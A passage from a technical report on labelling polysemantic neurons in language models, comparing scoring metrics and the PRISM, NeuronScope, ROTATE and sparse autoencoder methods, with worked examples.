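F1 is one of many scores in use. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring a label against a neuron's activations, most of them from earlier studies. Their introductory example has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on the pets. "Pet" ties with "animal" for perfect recall and with "dog" for perfect precision, so neither measure alone is enough to identify "pet" as the best label. Intersection over union (IoU) divides B by the number of passages that make the neuron fire, match the label or do both. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

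Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity tests. The first takes a correct label and deletes half of its matches at random, as if the label were too narrow. The second adds random false matches until the label has twice as many matches, as if it were too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. They required a drop of at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

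Five scores passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The paper treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passed but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

Recall never fell when a label gained false matches. This is a serious problem for the very common check of looking at a neuron's top-activating examples and deciding whether the label fits them. That check in effect measures only recall, so a label can't fail it for being too broad.

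Most of the other failures occur because neurons fire rarely. In the invented counts, plain accuracy (the share of passages for which the label's prediction is right) is 99.3% for "the brand" and 99.0% for the five-item list. A label that matched nothing would also get 99.0%, because accuracy depends mostly on the 9,900 passages where the neuron doesn't fire. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of those 9,900 passages that the label correctly excludes. The list scores highest on this measure at 99.5%, but "leisure and consumer goods" scores 90%, above "the brand" at 70%. A false prediction barely lowers the score, because the formula divides the number of false predictions by 9,900. Correlation ranks the labels in the same order as F1, with 0.70 for the list, 0.56 for "the brand" and 0.20 for the broad label.

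Correlation passes only if the text is a fair sample, which the simulation test's mixture of top-activating and random excerpts is not. When Oikarinen and colleagues used half top-activating and half random text, the score fell for only 60% of real neurons in the test with added matches, compared with nearly 100% when they sampled the text uniformly. They also compared scores on neurons whose correct concept they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation on uniform samples had the highest result of all, 0.88, compared with 0.66 for correlation on the mixed samples.

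Mixed samples often catch labels that are far too broad but usually miss ones that are only moderately too broad. The five-item list makes 100 false predictions in 10,000 passages, so five random passages would include one about 5% of the time. Five random passages would expose "leisure and consumer goods" about 65% of the time, because that label is wrong about much more text.

Mixed samples did better in the test with deleted matches, where the score fell for 88% of real neurons. This result is less reassuring for polysemantic neurons because the test deletes matches at random. Half the top-activating excerpts lose their matches too, which makes the error easy to see. The label "the brand" instead misses the illustrative neuron's weaker themes, which seldom appear among its top-activating excerpts.

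Incomplete labels can also pass tests that compare a neuron's average activation on matching and non-matching text, such as the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a correct label's matches, this difference in averages fell for only 60% of real neurons. They describe a polysemantic neuron as one that fires on any of several concepts, so a label that names only one of them is too narrow. For such neurons, the most important measurement is recall on real text, including text that activates the neuron only moderately.

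### What steering a neuron can show

Precision and recall describe when a neuron fires. To find out how it affects the output, researchers change its activation and look at what the model writes. *Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) did this with a "dog" neuron, number 1,442 in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B.

Davies found the neuron by multiplying the "in" weights of all the model's neurons by the unembedding, which took less than eight seconds on one graphics card. This is vocabulary projection applied to weights that read from the residual stream instead of weights that write to it. Neuron 1,442 stood out because "dog" scored much higher than most of its other top tokens. Words such as "puppy" and translations of "dog" also scored highly.

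Davies next clamped the neuron, holding its output at a fixed value. At strong positive values, the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" rose above 0.9, and at strong negative values it fell to zero. Davies then clamped the same neuron at 145 in the chat version of the model and asked it for its favourite animal. The clamped model always chose dogs, whereas the unaltered model had also named elephants, cats and sloths. One of the clamped model's answers praised a nonexistent breed called "houndshounds".

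This is good evidence that the neuron can promote "dog", but not that it does nothing else. "Dog" was already a likely answer to the question, so other promoted words would have had little chance to appear.

The illustrative neuron could pass the same test as a motorcycle neuron on one prompt and as a carnival neuron on another, so an experimenter who tried only one prompt could miss the other label. Its invented scores are 0.7 for "motorcycle" and 0.5 for "carnival". Suppose we clamp its activation at 10 and ignore the other words it promotes. If the text so far is "He put on his helmet and got on his", and the model gives "motorcycle" a probability of 5% and "carnival" 0.001%, the clamp would raise "motorcycle" to 98%, while "carnival" would stay below 0.003%. If the text is instead "On Saturday we took the children to the", with "carnival" at 2% and "motorcycle" at 0.001%, the same clamp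 would raise "carnival" to 75% and "motorcycle" to only 0.3%.

Two of Davies's other results show that a neuron's label may only loosely match its effect. When Davies clamped a last-layer neuron for "California" at a strong negative value, the probability of that word rose to nearly 1, the reverse of what the label suggests. One possible reason is that the search used reading weights, and a neuron's output weights may point in a different direction. A search for "Dumbledore" found a neuron for "wizard" instead, and clamping it made the model talk about wizards in general. Davies attributes this to several concepts sharing the neuron, but clamping would have the same effect if the neuron represented only the broad concept of wizards.

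The size of the clamp also matters. Davies describes 145 as an arbitrarily high value, so the experiment shows what the neuron can do under extreme conditions rather than what it normally does. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, describes a neuron that slightly favours specific entities over generic words, by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits, but only within a narrow band of activations. Setting the neuron to zero or pushing it far in either direction sharply reduced the effect.

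A stronger test of the label "this neuron is only about dogs" would use prompts on many subjects, keep the activation within its normal range, and record every token whose probability changed. Researchers could also switch the neuron off on ordinary text and check whether predictions got worse only where dogs were relevant. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this when they ablated their French neurons.

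### Different concepts at different activations

If a neuron responds to several concepts at different strengths, its label could give a range of activations for each concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* explores this idea in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Its "neurons" are single coordinates of the residual stream, mostly in the second-to-last layer, rather than MLP units. Its concepts are the categories of standard datasets, such as the four topics in a news dataset (world, sports, business, and science and technology).

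A coordinate's activations on examples of one concept roughly follow a bell curve. For coordinate 1525 in Llama, news stories with activations near the science-and-technology average were about microprocessors. Stories with higher activations mixed technology with business, and those with the lowest activations mixed it with world news and sport.

The researchers defined a concept's range as its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers about 98.8% of a bell curve. To make a model lose a concept, they set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell within that range. They compared this with setting the same coordinates to zero on all inputs. In both cases they used 50% of the coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. An ideal intervention would eliminate the model's accuracy on the target concept without affecting its accuracy on other concepts. The table gives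 the drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Target, always zeroed | Other concepts, always zeroed | Target, zeroed within range | Other concepts, zeroed within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

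Intervening within a range damages the target almost as much and everything else less. It also harms Llama's general ability to predict text less. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 or 13 without them. Some of this improvement would occur even if ranges had nothing to do with concepts, because intervening within a range changes fewer activations. Researchers could measure how much by zeroing the same number of activations at random and comparing the results.

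In GPT-2, the gain is close to what one would hope for. In Llama, the other concepts still lose 48 to 66 points on these two datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that concepts overlap only minimally. The overlap reported in its appendix varies widely. In BERT, 86% of the comparisons between pairs of encyclopedia categories showed less than 25% overlap. In Llama, on a dataset of emotions, only 4% of comparisons did, and 42% showed more than 75%.

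Activation ranges would barely separate the illustrative neuron's themes. With the activations assumed earlier (averages of 5 on the brand and 4 on each of the other themes, and a standard deviation of 1), the brand's range runs from 2.5 to 7.5, and about 93% of the activations on motorcycles fall inside it. Ranges would separate two themes almost completely only if their averages were about five standard deviations apart, so five themes would need averages of, say, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20.

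*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), from a partly overlapping team, describes a method that handles this better. It estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. For the illustrative neuron, an activation of 4.5 is equally likely under all five themes, so the method would reduce it by only 20%. An activation of 7 probably comes from the brand, so the method would reduce it by about 75%. The method raised perplexity less than any alternative the team tried.

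### Is the overlap criterion too loose?

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also claims that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are polysemantic, based on a generous criterion. For each concept, the researchers rank the coordinates by average absolute activation and call the top 30% salient. They count a coordinate as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept.

If 30% of the coordinates count as salient for each concept, the sets for four concepts add up to 120% of the coordinates, so some overlap is unavoidable. With the 14 encyclopedia categories, the average coordinate is salient for 4.2 of them, whatever it responds to. The sets for two concepts needn't overlap at all, and in a collection of film reviews the overlap between the sets for positive and negative reviews was over 60%, twice what random selection would give. But a coordinate that responded to a single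 concept, film reviews in general, would also be salient for both.

The ranking also fails to compare a coordinate's activation on one concept with its activation on others. A coordinate with the same large value on all text would be salient for every concept in every dataset, so it would count as highly polysemantic even though its activation didn't distinguish between concepts.

Fereidouni and colleagues used a stricter cut-off, the top 80 coordinates per concept in Gemma-2-2B. About 9% of the salient coordinates appeared in all 14 encyclopedia categories, and about 38% in all four parts of speech in a grammar dataset. Four sets this small would share almost no coordinates if chosen at random, so chance does not explain the overlap. But the ranking still uses average activation, so coordinates with large values on all text could account for much of the overlap.

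They call such counts coarse-grained and propose a separability score, based on the distance between a coordinate's activation distributions for different concepts. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical, as they would be for the constant coordinate, and 1 if they never overlap. Gemma-2-2B's average scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 across five datasets, well short of clean separation.

Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a neuron with clearly distinct distributions for several concepts might still count as monosemantic. This report uses the word differently, and their usage leaves out the neuron's output. Even if the illustrative neuron had five perfectly separate ranges, a text about motorcycles would still raise the logits of words for toys and carnivals.

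## Describing one neuron by several concepts

A label can list several concepts instead of one, but then someone has to decide which concepts and how many to list. PRISM and NeuronScope take the concepts from texts that activate the neuron, while ROTATE takes them from the neuron's weights.

### PRISM: grouping the activating texts

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) first widen the sample given to the explainer. PRISM runs a model on 512-token excerpts from a large web corpus and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. It then keeps 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of averages, rather than only the few with the highest.

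A second network turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means clustering sorts the vectors into five groups. It starts with five centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest averages in each group and writes one label per group.

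The wider sample would already help with the illustrative neuron. In the invented corpus, the brand fills about eight of the top ten places, but the top 1% contains 600 excerpts. About 275 of these concern the brand, and about 80 each concern motorcycles, cars, toys and carnivals, so there is plenty of evidence for all five themes.

The drawback of averaging over 512 tokens is that PRISM favours themes that keep the neuron active throughout a text. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and zero on the rest averages only 0.02, so an article that mentions the brand once would have a very low average.

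The number of groups is also fixed, so a neuron gets five labels whether it has one concept or eight. To tell these cases apart, Kopf and colleagues compute the average cosine similarity between the five labels' vectors. A high value means that the labels repeat one idea. For one sparse autoencoder feature, all five labels mention time and differ only in context. For a GPT-2 XL neuron with a mixture of topics, the value was 0.38. People who wrote their own labels for the same groups rated how well those labels fitted together at 0.40. Kopf and colleagues found strong agreement overall, but they tested only eight such cases, with seven people rating them.

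In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels for the same neuron were often only slightly more similar than labels picked at random. Kopf and colleagues suggest that Llama's neurons have more diverse concepts. But wrong labels would also have little in common, and the scores suggest that many of the labels are wrong.

### How PRISM's labels score

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues have Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then compare the neuron's activations on those texts and on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a text written to fit the label activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested 60 neurons per model, 20 from each of three layers.

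| Labels | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's single labels | 0.64 | not available |
| Transluce's single labels | not available | 0.59 |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined labels | not available | 0.55 |

Picking the best of five labels after seeing their scores raises the result even when the labels are useless. With ten texts per label, luck alone would lift the best of five uninformative labels to about 0.61. In a control test with random labels, Kopf and colleagues got 0.65 for the best of five, slightly more than OpenAI's single labels achieved. The best of five real labels scored 0.85, well above the control, so PRISM usually finds at least one informative label for a GPT-2 XL neuron.

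The Llama results are weaker. If the best label averages 0.71 and all five average 0.52, the other four must average about 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Someone who read all five labels without knowing which was best would mostly be reading uninformative ones.

PRISM is meant to describe a neuron better with several labels than with one, but neither figure measures whether it does. A label that names only the brand would score close to 1 for the illustrative neuron, and so would five labels that all name the brand. Researchers would have to measure the combined recall of the five labels to test whether they improve on one.

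PRISM is also slow, taking about nine minutes per neuron on one graphics card. At that rate, one card would take nearly eight years to label every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### NeuronScope: grouping statements about the texts

NeuronScope lets the number of concepts vary, and it groups statements from draft explanations instead of the texts themselves. GPT-4o reads the neuron's top-activating excerpts and writes several broad drafts that include every plausible pattern. It then splits the drafts into single-condition statements, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model turns the statements into vectors, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups them by finding dense regions, so nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand.

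NeuronScope takes the statement nearest the centre of each group and tries to improve it over up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones. NeuronScope keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These averages come from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well respond to more concepts than a typical neuron does.

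The final labels scored 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama, 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma and 0.56 to 0.59 in Qwen. The rewriting rounds account for about 0.05 to 0.10 of these scores. This is useful evidence for the rewriting, but it comes from comparing two versions of NeuronScope that both use several concepts. Liu and colleagues give examples, but no scores, to compare their labels with single labels made by Transluce's method, so their results don't show that several concepts predict activations better than one.

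The examples also raise doubts about the counts. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, the single label is American city names, particularly in connection with universities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gives three concepts: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. These are three guesses, each broader than the last, at the scope of one concept. The single label seems at least as informative as the three concepts.

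Neuron 8893 in the same layer shows the opposite error. One of its drafts describes activity on "Calculate", "Compute" and similar words, while the others describe comment marks and unfinished code. NeuronScope's final six concepts are all about symbols, comments or defects in code, and none covers calculation. The number of concepts therefore depends partly on how GPT-4o happened to word its drafts. A neuron with five statements about one theme can look more polysemantic than a neuron with two unrelated themes.

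### ROTATE: splitting the weights

Both of these methods depend on which texts the researchers searched. ROTATE, the method of Avrahamy and colleagues, avoids this by starting with a neuron's weight vector w and searching for directions that each affect a small group of tokens. They call these directions vocabulary channels. To find a channel v, ROTATE minimises the loss

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

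The first term rewards high vocabulary kurtosis, meaning an effect concentrated on a few tokens. The second term is a penalty that is zero when v points the same way as w and grows as v turns away. The constant λ sets the balance between them. With only the reward, the search would find the direction with the most concentrated effect on the vocabulary, regardless of the neuron, and with only the penalty it would return w.

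ROTATE doesn't adjust v directly. It adjusts another vector, h, and obtains v by reflecting w:

v = wR, where R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and R reflects a vector in a mirror perpendicular to h. In two dimensions, for example, h = (1, −1) turns w = (3, 1) into v = (1, 3). A reflection preserves length, so the search can't raise its reward by making v longer. Otherwise v can be any vector of the same length as w, because some reflection turns w into each of them. A true rotation takes two reflections, but Avrahamy and colleagues found that one reflection worked just as well.

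After ROTATE finds a channel, it masks the tokens responsible for it, which are those whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. Masked tokens no longer add to the reward, so the next search has to find another group. ROTATE repeats this 50 times for each weight vector. It also masks glitch tokens from the start.

In a test on 50 neurons, 20 searches with masking together accounted for 78% of the length of w. Without masking, the searches kept finding much the same channel and accounted for only 19%.

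In the six-neuron code, neuron 1's output weights were the sum of five perpendicular directions of length 1, one per theme. A perfect split would make the motorcycle channel the motorcycle direction alone. That direction has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the neuron's weights, which is an angle of about 63 degrees. The penalty therefore can't be very strict, because even a correct channel lies far from the neuron's weights.

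### Two neurons in Gemma-2-2B

Neuron 6528 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of the model, is the documented example closest to the illustrative neuron, since its output weights combine riding, parents and machinery. Its input weights are mostly about riding, but the gate weights also have a channel for "platform" and one for "school", which Avrahamy and colleagues describe as making the neuron less active. The "in" weights also have a channel for the word fragment "gl".

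A positive activation of this neuron suppresses words about riding. A reader who sees only the list of themes, without their signs, might wrongly expect the neuron to promote those words in a text about horses.

The sign of the activation matters even more for neuron 9005, which promotes polarity words when its activation is positive and words such as "until" when its activation is negative. The positive side also has one channel for punctuation that closes a piece of code and another for dashes. The negative side has separate channels for contractions, for words meaning "until" in several languages, and for waiting.

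A neuron's channels can also be closely related. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads "instructions", "loyalty" and "control", and its output channels contain "follow", "orders" and "obedience". These could easily all belong to one concept, obedience. ROTATE extracts 50 channels regardless of how closely they are related, so the number of channels doesn't measure polysemanticity.

### Why inputs separate and outputs don't

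When neuron 9005 has a positive activation, it promotes the polarity words, the closing punctuation and the dashes together. But on its input side, a single text can match one channel and barely affect the others.

The formulas explain the difference. Suppose a neuron's gate weights are the sum of a motorcycle part and a carnival part:

w_gate · x = (v_motorcycle · x) + (v_carnival · x)

The vector x changes with the text. On a motorcycle review the two terms might be 3 and 0, and on a fairground advertisement 0 and 3, so one can work out from the text which part made the neuron active. The neuron then adds this to the residual stream:

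a × w_out = a × u_motorcycle + a × u_carnival

Here u_motorcycle and u_carnival are the two parts of the neuron's output weights. Neither depends on x, and the same activation a multiplies both. If the motorcycle review and the advertisement produce the same activation, the neuron adds the same vector in both cases, so its output does not distinguish the two texts.

The sign of a neuron's activation can partly separate its concepts, as in neuron 9005. But it distinguishes at most two sets of words, and the words in each set are still promoted or suppressed together.

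A list of concepts therefore means different things as an input label and as an output label. As an input label, "the brand, motorcycles, cars, toys, carnivals" means that any one of these concepts is enough to activate the neuron, while as an output label it means that the neuron promotes words for all of them together. PRISM and NeuronScope describe only inputs, so a good five-part label from either of them would not explain the neuron's list of promoted words.

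### Testing the channels on text

ROTATE finds channels without using any text, so texts can provide an independent test. Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to the gate weights of 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and a few texts that activated it strongly. Another prompt then produced 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the unrelated ones. Faithfulness is the share of channels that passed.

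A separate completeness test used texts that strongly activate the neuron. For each text, the researchers selected the channel that best matched the model's internal state and mixed its description with four from other neurons. A judge model had to pick the right description, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
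|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, better autoencoder baseline | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, better autoencoder baseline | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The baselines describe a neuron using the 15 sparse autoencoder features whose vectors align best with its weights. Their faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 across two ways of describing the features, compared with 0.46 to 0.71 for ROTATE. The comparison somewhat favours ROTATE because researchers trained the autoencoders to split the residual stream rather than neuron weights. In the completeness test, ROTATE could also choose the best match from 50 channels, while the baselines had only 15 features.

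The random baseline is a more useful comparison. ROTATE's channels pass two to three times as often as the baseline, so they contain information about what activates the neuron. But more than half of the channels in Gemma fail, so the description of a single channel picked from a Gemma neuron's list is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Turning channels into a label

Fifty channels are too many for a label, so Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model condense 25 gate channels and 25 "in" channels for each neuron into at most 50 words, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. A judge model then compared these labels with other labels for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given two labels and a text that activated the neuron, the judge chose the label that explained the activation better. A label won only if the judge chose it both when it was shown first and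 when it was shown second.

ROTATE won 63 to 69% of comparisons against Transluce's labels on moderate activations, meaning texts ranked between 100th and 500th by how strongly they activate the neuron. One would expect labels based on top examples to do worst in this range. Labels based on both top examples and vocabulary projection performed closer to ROTATE, and nearly tied with it on the strongest activations.

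However, the judge's instructions favoured labels with many themes. The judge was to choose a label if any one of its themes explained the text, without penalising it for the others. This measures something like recall and ignores precision, so "leisure and consumer goods" would have done very well for the illustrative neuron.

In one of ROTATE's published wins over Transluce, the text was a holiday review, and the neuron was active on the words "in the" before the name of a dining room. ROTATE's label began with the word "the" and also listed workplace interactions, code overrides, strength, logins, place names and possibly female names. Transluce's label mentioned proper nouns and contexts of inquiry or explanation. ROTATE's label won, but neither is much use, and almost any English paragraph would fit ROTATE's. In one of the published losses, the text was about prose poems. Transluce's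 label mentioned poetic forms, while ROTATE's listed code, word fragments and coupons.

ROTATE's labels may still be better than Transluce's on moderate activations. Measuring their precision would show how much of the advantage comes from listing more themes, for instance by checking how often the neuron fires on texts that match each theme.

### Do the channels reveal content or create it?

The channels ROTATE finds may not have been in the neuron's weights to begin with. ROTATE favors concentrated groups of words, and a language model's vocabulary contains many such groups. For example, "Ride", "Ride" with a space before it, "riding" and "rides" have similar vectors, so any direction near them will have high kurtosis. A flexible enough search could find such a group for any vector.

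The six-neuron code shows how much freedom the search has. Neuron 1 has no volcano part, so its weights are perpendicular to the volcano direction. Yet one vector has a cosine of 0.45 with those weights and 0.89 with the volcano direction, and its penalty is exactly the same as that of the perfect motorcycle channel. The search would rank motorcycles higher because their channel is a little more concentrated, but it runs for 50 rounds and there are only five real themes. Once the search has masked those five, volcanoes would be a good candidate.

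Words from a real theme and an invented one should rank differently in the neuron's raw list. Motorcycle words are at the top of neuron 1's list, while volcano words have a score of zero and should be in the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues ran a similar check on the gate weights of 20 neurons in Gemma. They looked up every channel's top 50 tokens in the list that plain vocabulary projection gives for the same weights. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. If the 50 channels had divided the top 2,500 tokens among themselves, the median would have been about 1,250.

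They conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that vocabulary projection misses. The result also fits the less favorable explanation, that most of the channels are like the volcano channel.

The check leaves some doubt in the other direction. A channel's theme may rest on only five or ten of its 50 tokens, and the median would mostly reflect the others. A median near the middle could also result from some tokens ranking near the top of the raw list and others near the bottom. A low rank matters less for gate weights than for output weights, because by layer 18 the residual stream holds much more than the current word's own vector. A text about riding might therefore activate a neuron even if the vector for "ride" alone would not.

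One argument that the channels are real is that ROTATE finds similar ones from different starting points. Avrahamy and colleagues ran it from four random starting points on 50 neurons and matched the channels across runs. The matched channels had an average cosine of 0.9 and a top-token overlap of 0.8. But every run used the same weights, vocabulary and loss, so a spurious theme could recur just as reliably.

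The channels' combined reconstruction of the weights, with a cosine above 0.95, is also weak evidence. The penalty makes every channel resemble w to some extent, and when many such vectors are added, the resemblance accumulates while the differences cancel. Fifty vectors that each had a cosine of 0.45 with w, and otherwise had nothing in common, would add up to a vector with a cosine of about 0.96 with w.

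The ablation experiments seem more direct. To remove a channel from the weights, the researchers subtract the part of w that lies along it:

w′ = w − ((w · v)/(v · v)) v

On the input side, removing the channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing other channels barely changed it. Some of this contrast follows from the method, because subtracting a channel lowers the gate product by an amount proportional to v · x, and the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with the largest v · x. However, this assignment does not guarantee a drop almost to zero.

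Output weights need a different test, because a neuron's output channels can't be matched to texts. Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that gets a model to turn an internal vector into words. They gave the model a prompt in which it repeats items such as "cat" and "hello", replaced the next item's vector with the neuron's output weights multiplied by 400, and recorded the tokens that followed. Removing a channel cut the share of recorded tokens associated with that channel by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that share by 14 to 24% on average. The standard deviations were between 55 and 60 percentage points, so the share must have fallen in many cases.

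The large drop is not conclusive, because subtraction can suppress a word that the neuron never promoted. Suppose "volcano" has a raw score of 0 and a score of 1 in an invented channel. Subtracting 0.4 of that channel lowers the word's score to −0.4. A lower count of volcano words afterwards would therefore not show that the neuron had promoted them.

How often the tokens appeared before the ablation matters more. For neuron 9005's channel of contractions, they made up about 18% of the output from the intact weights and about 2% after the ablation. An invented theme should not account for that much of the intact output, so this is good evidence that the channel is real. It can't show that every other channel is real, since a percentage drop is meaningless for a channel whose tokens never appeared. Patchscopes also inserts the weights at the start of the model and at an enormous scale, which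 is far from how the neuron normally affects the output.

The best evidence that ROTATE's channels aren't all inventions comes from comparing it with a much simpler method, which divides the raw list into groups, with the top 50 tokens as the first channel, the next 50 as the second, and so on. The researchers described and tested these groups in the same way as ROTATE's channels, on 20 neurons in Gemma. The groups scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4% for completeness, both below chance, while ROTATE scored 0.46 to 0.47 and 55 to 60% in the same layers. Invented channels would be hard to reconcile with ROTATE predicting what activates a neuron so much better than the neuron's top tokens do. The texts shown to the describing model can't explain the difference, because both methods used them.

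Slicing is a weak baseline, however. If the illustrative neuron's list mixes five themes throughout, every slice will contain all five, and its description will be as muddled as the list. A fairer baseline would group the top few hundred tokens by meaning before describing them.

ROTATE's input channels contain real information, but some of their themes are probably invented, so each description needs its own test. Running ROTATE on random vectors of the same length would help estimate how many are invented, because any clear themes it found there would come from the vocabulary and the search.

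For output weights, the raw list is still the better guide to a neuron's direct effect, because splitting the weights into channels doesn't change what the neuron adds to each token's logit. If "carnival" has a raw score near zero, the neuron doesn't directly promote it, even if one of the neuron's channels is full of carnival words.

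## When to label something other than a single neuron

If a model spreads a motorcycle feature over several neurons, a correct label for any one of them has to mention motorcycles and everything else that neuron helps represent. It may be better to label the whole group or, more generally, a direction. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron in the layer, and together the weights describe the activation pattern that represents one feature. A single neuron is the special case where all but one of the weights are zero.

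One could instead try to train models whose neurons each have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires on two of the features gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model always guesses between two tokens.

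### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for feature directions in a model that has already finished training. Its input x is the vector of a layer's activations at one text position, and it computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line, the encoder, produces one number f_i for each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those numbers. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its f_i. The vectors b_e and b_d are learned constants. Training minimises

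L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

averaged over many text positions. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most of the f_i to zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking the f_i and lengthening the directions.

In the six-neuron code, neurons 1 and 3 are on when motorcycles are the only active concept, so x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A dictionary with one feature per neuron can rebuild x with two features active at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a motorcycle direction, (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0, 0, 0), can rebuild it with one feature active at 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty favours the motorcycle feature.

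The encoder also has to keep that feature off when a different concept turns on neuron 1. It can multiply the activations of neurons 1 and 3 by 1.41, add the results and subtract 1.41. This gives 1.41 for motorcycles and zero for carnivals, which turn on neuron 1 but not neuron 3.

A full dictionary for this code has 15 features, more than twice the number of neurons. Neuron 1 has a weight of 0.71 in five of them, one for each of its themes, and each of these features also uses one other neuron. On a motorcycle review, only the motorcycle feature is active, so its label can be a single word. If the five themes are equally common, the label "motorcycles" fits every firing of that feature but only a fifth of neuron 1's firings.

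However, the autoencoder can't recover information that the code has lost. On a text about toy motorcycles, the encoder above would activate the volcano feature along with the two correct ones, and no other encoder could determine which of the three concepts were present.

### How features compared with neurons in 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

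One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. No neuron is nearly as specific to Arabic. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one example. The feature has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative, so those neurons are less active when the feature is present. Neel Nanda, who repeated the work on another one-layer model and published his results alongside the paper, found that 92% of features drew on more than ten neurons and only 4% were well explained by a single neuron. The groups of two in the six-neuron code are therefore unrealistically small.

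One of the paper's authors compared typical features with typical neurons by scoring a mix of 162 without knowing which were which. He looked at samples from the whole range of activations, not just the highest. The score ran from 0 to 14 and took account of how specific an interpretation was and how well it fitted both the activating texts and the promoted tokens. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. The median for features, scored one activation range at a time, was 12.

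That is a very large gap, though it rests on one person's judgement. An automated test found a smaller one. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each unit from the texts that activated it, then used only that explanation to tell the unit's most promoted tokens from random ones. It got 74% right for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The test is demanding because a label based on inputs has to predict outputs. However, the model being studied has only one layer, and a unit's inputs and outputs can differ more in a deeper model.

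### Do concepts separate better in an autoencoder?

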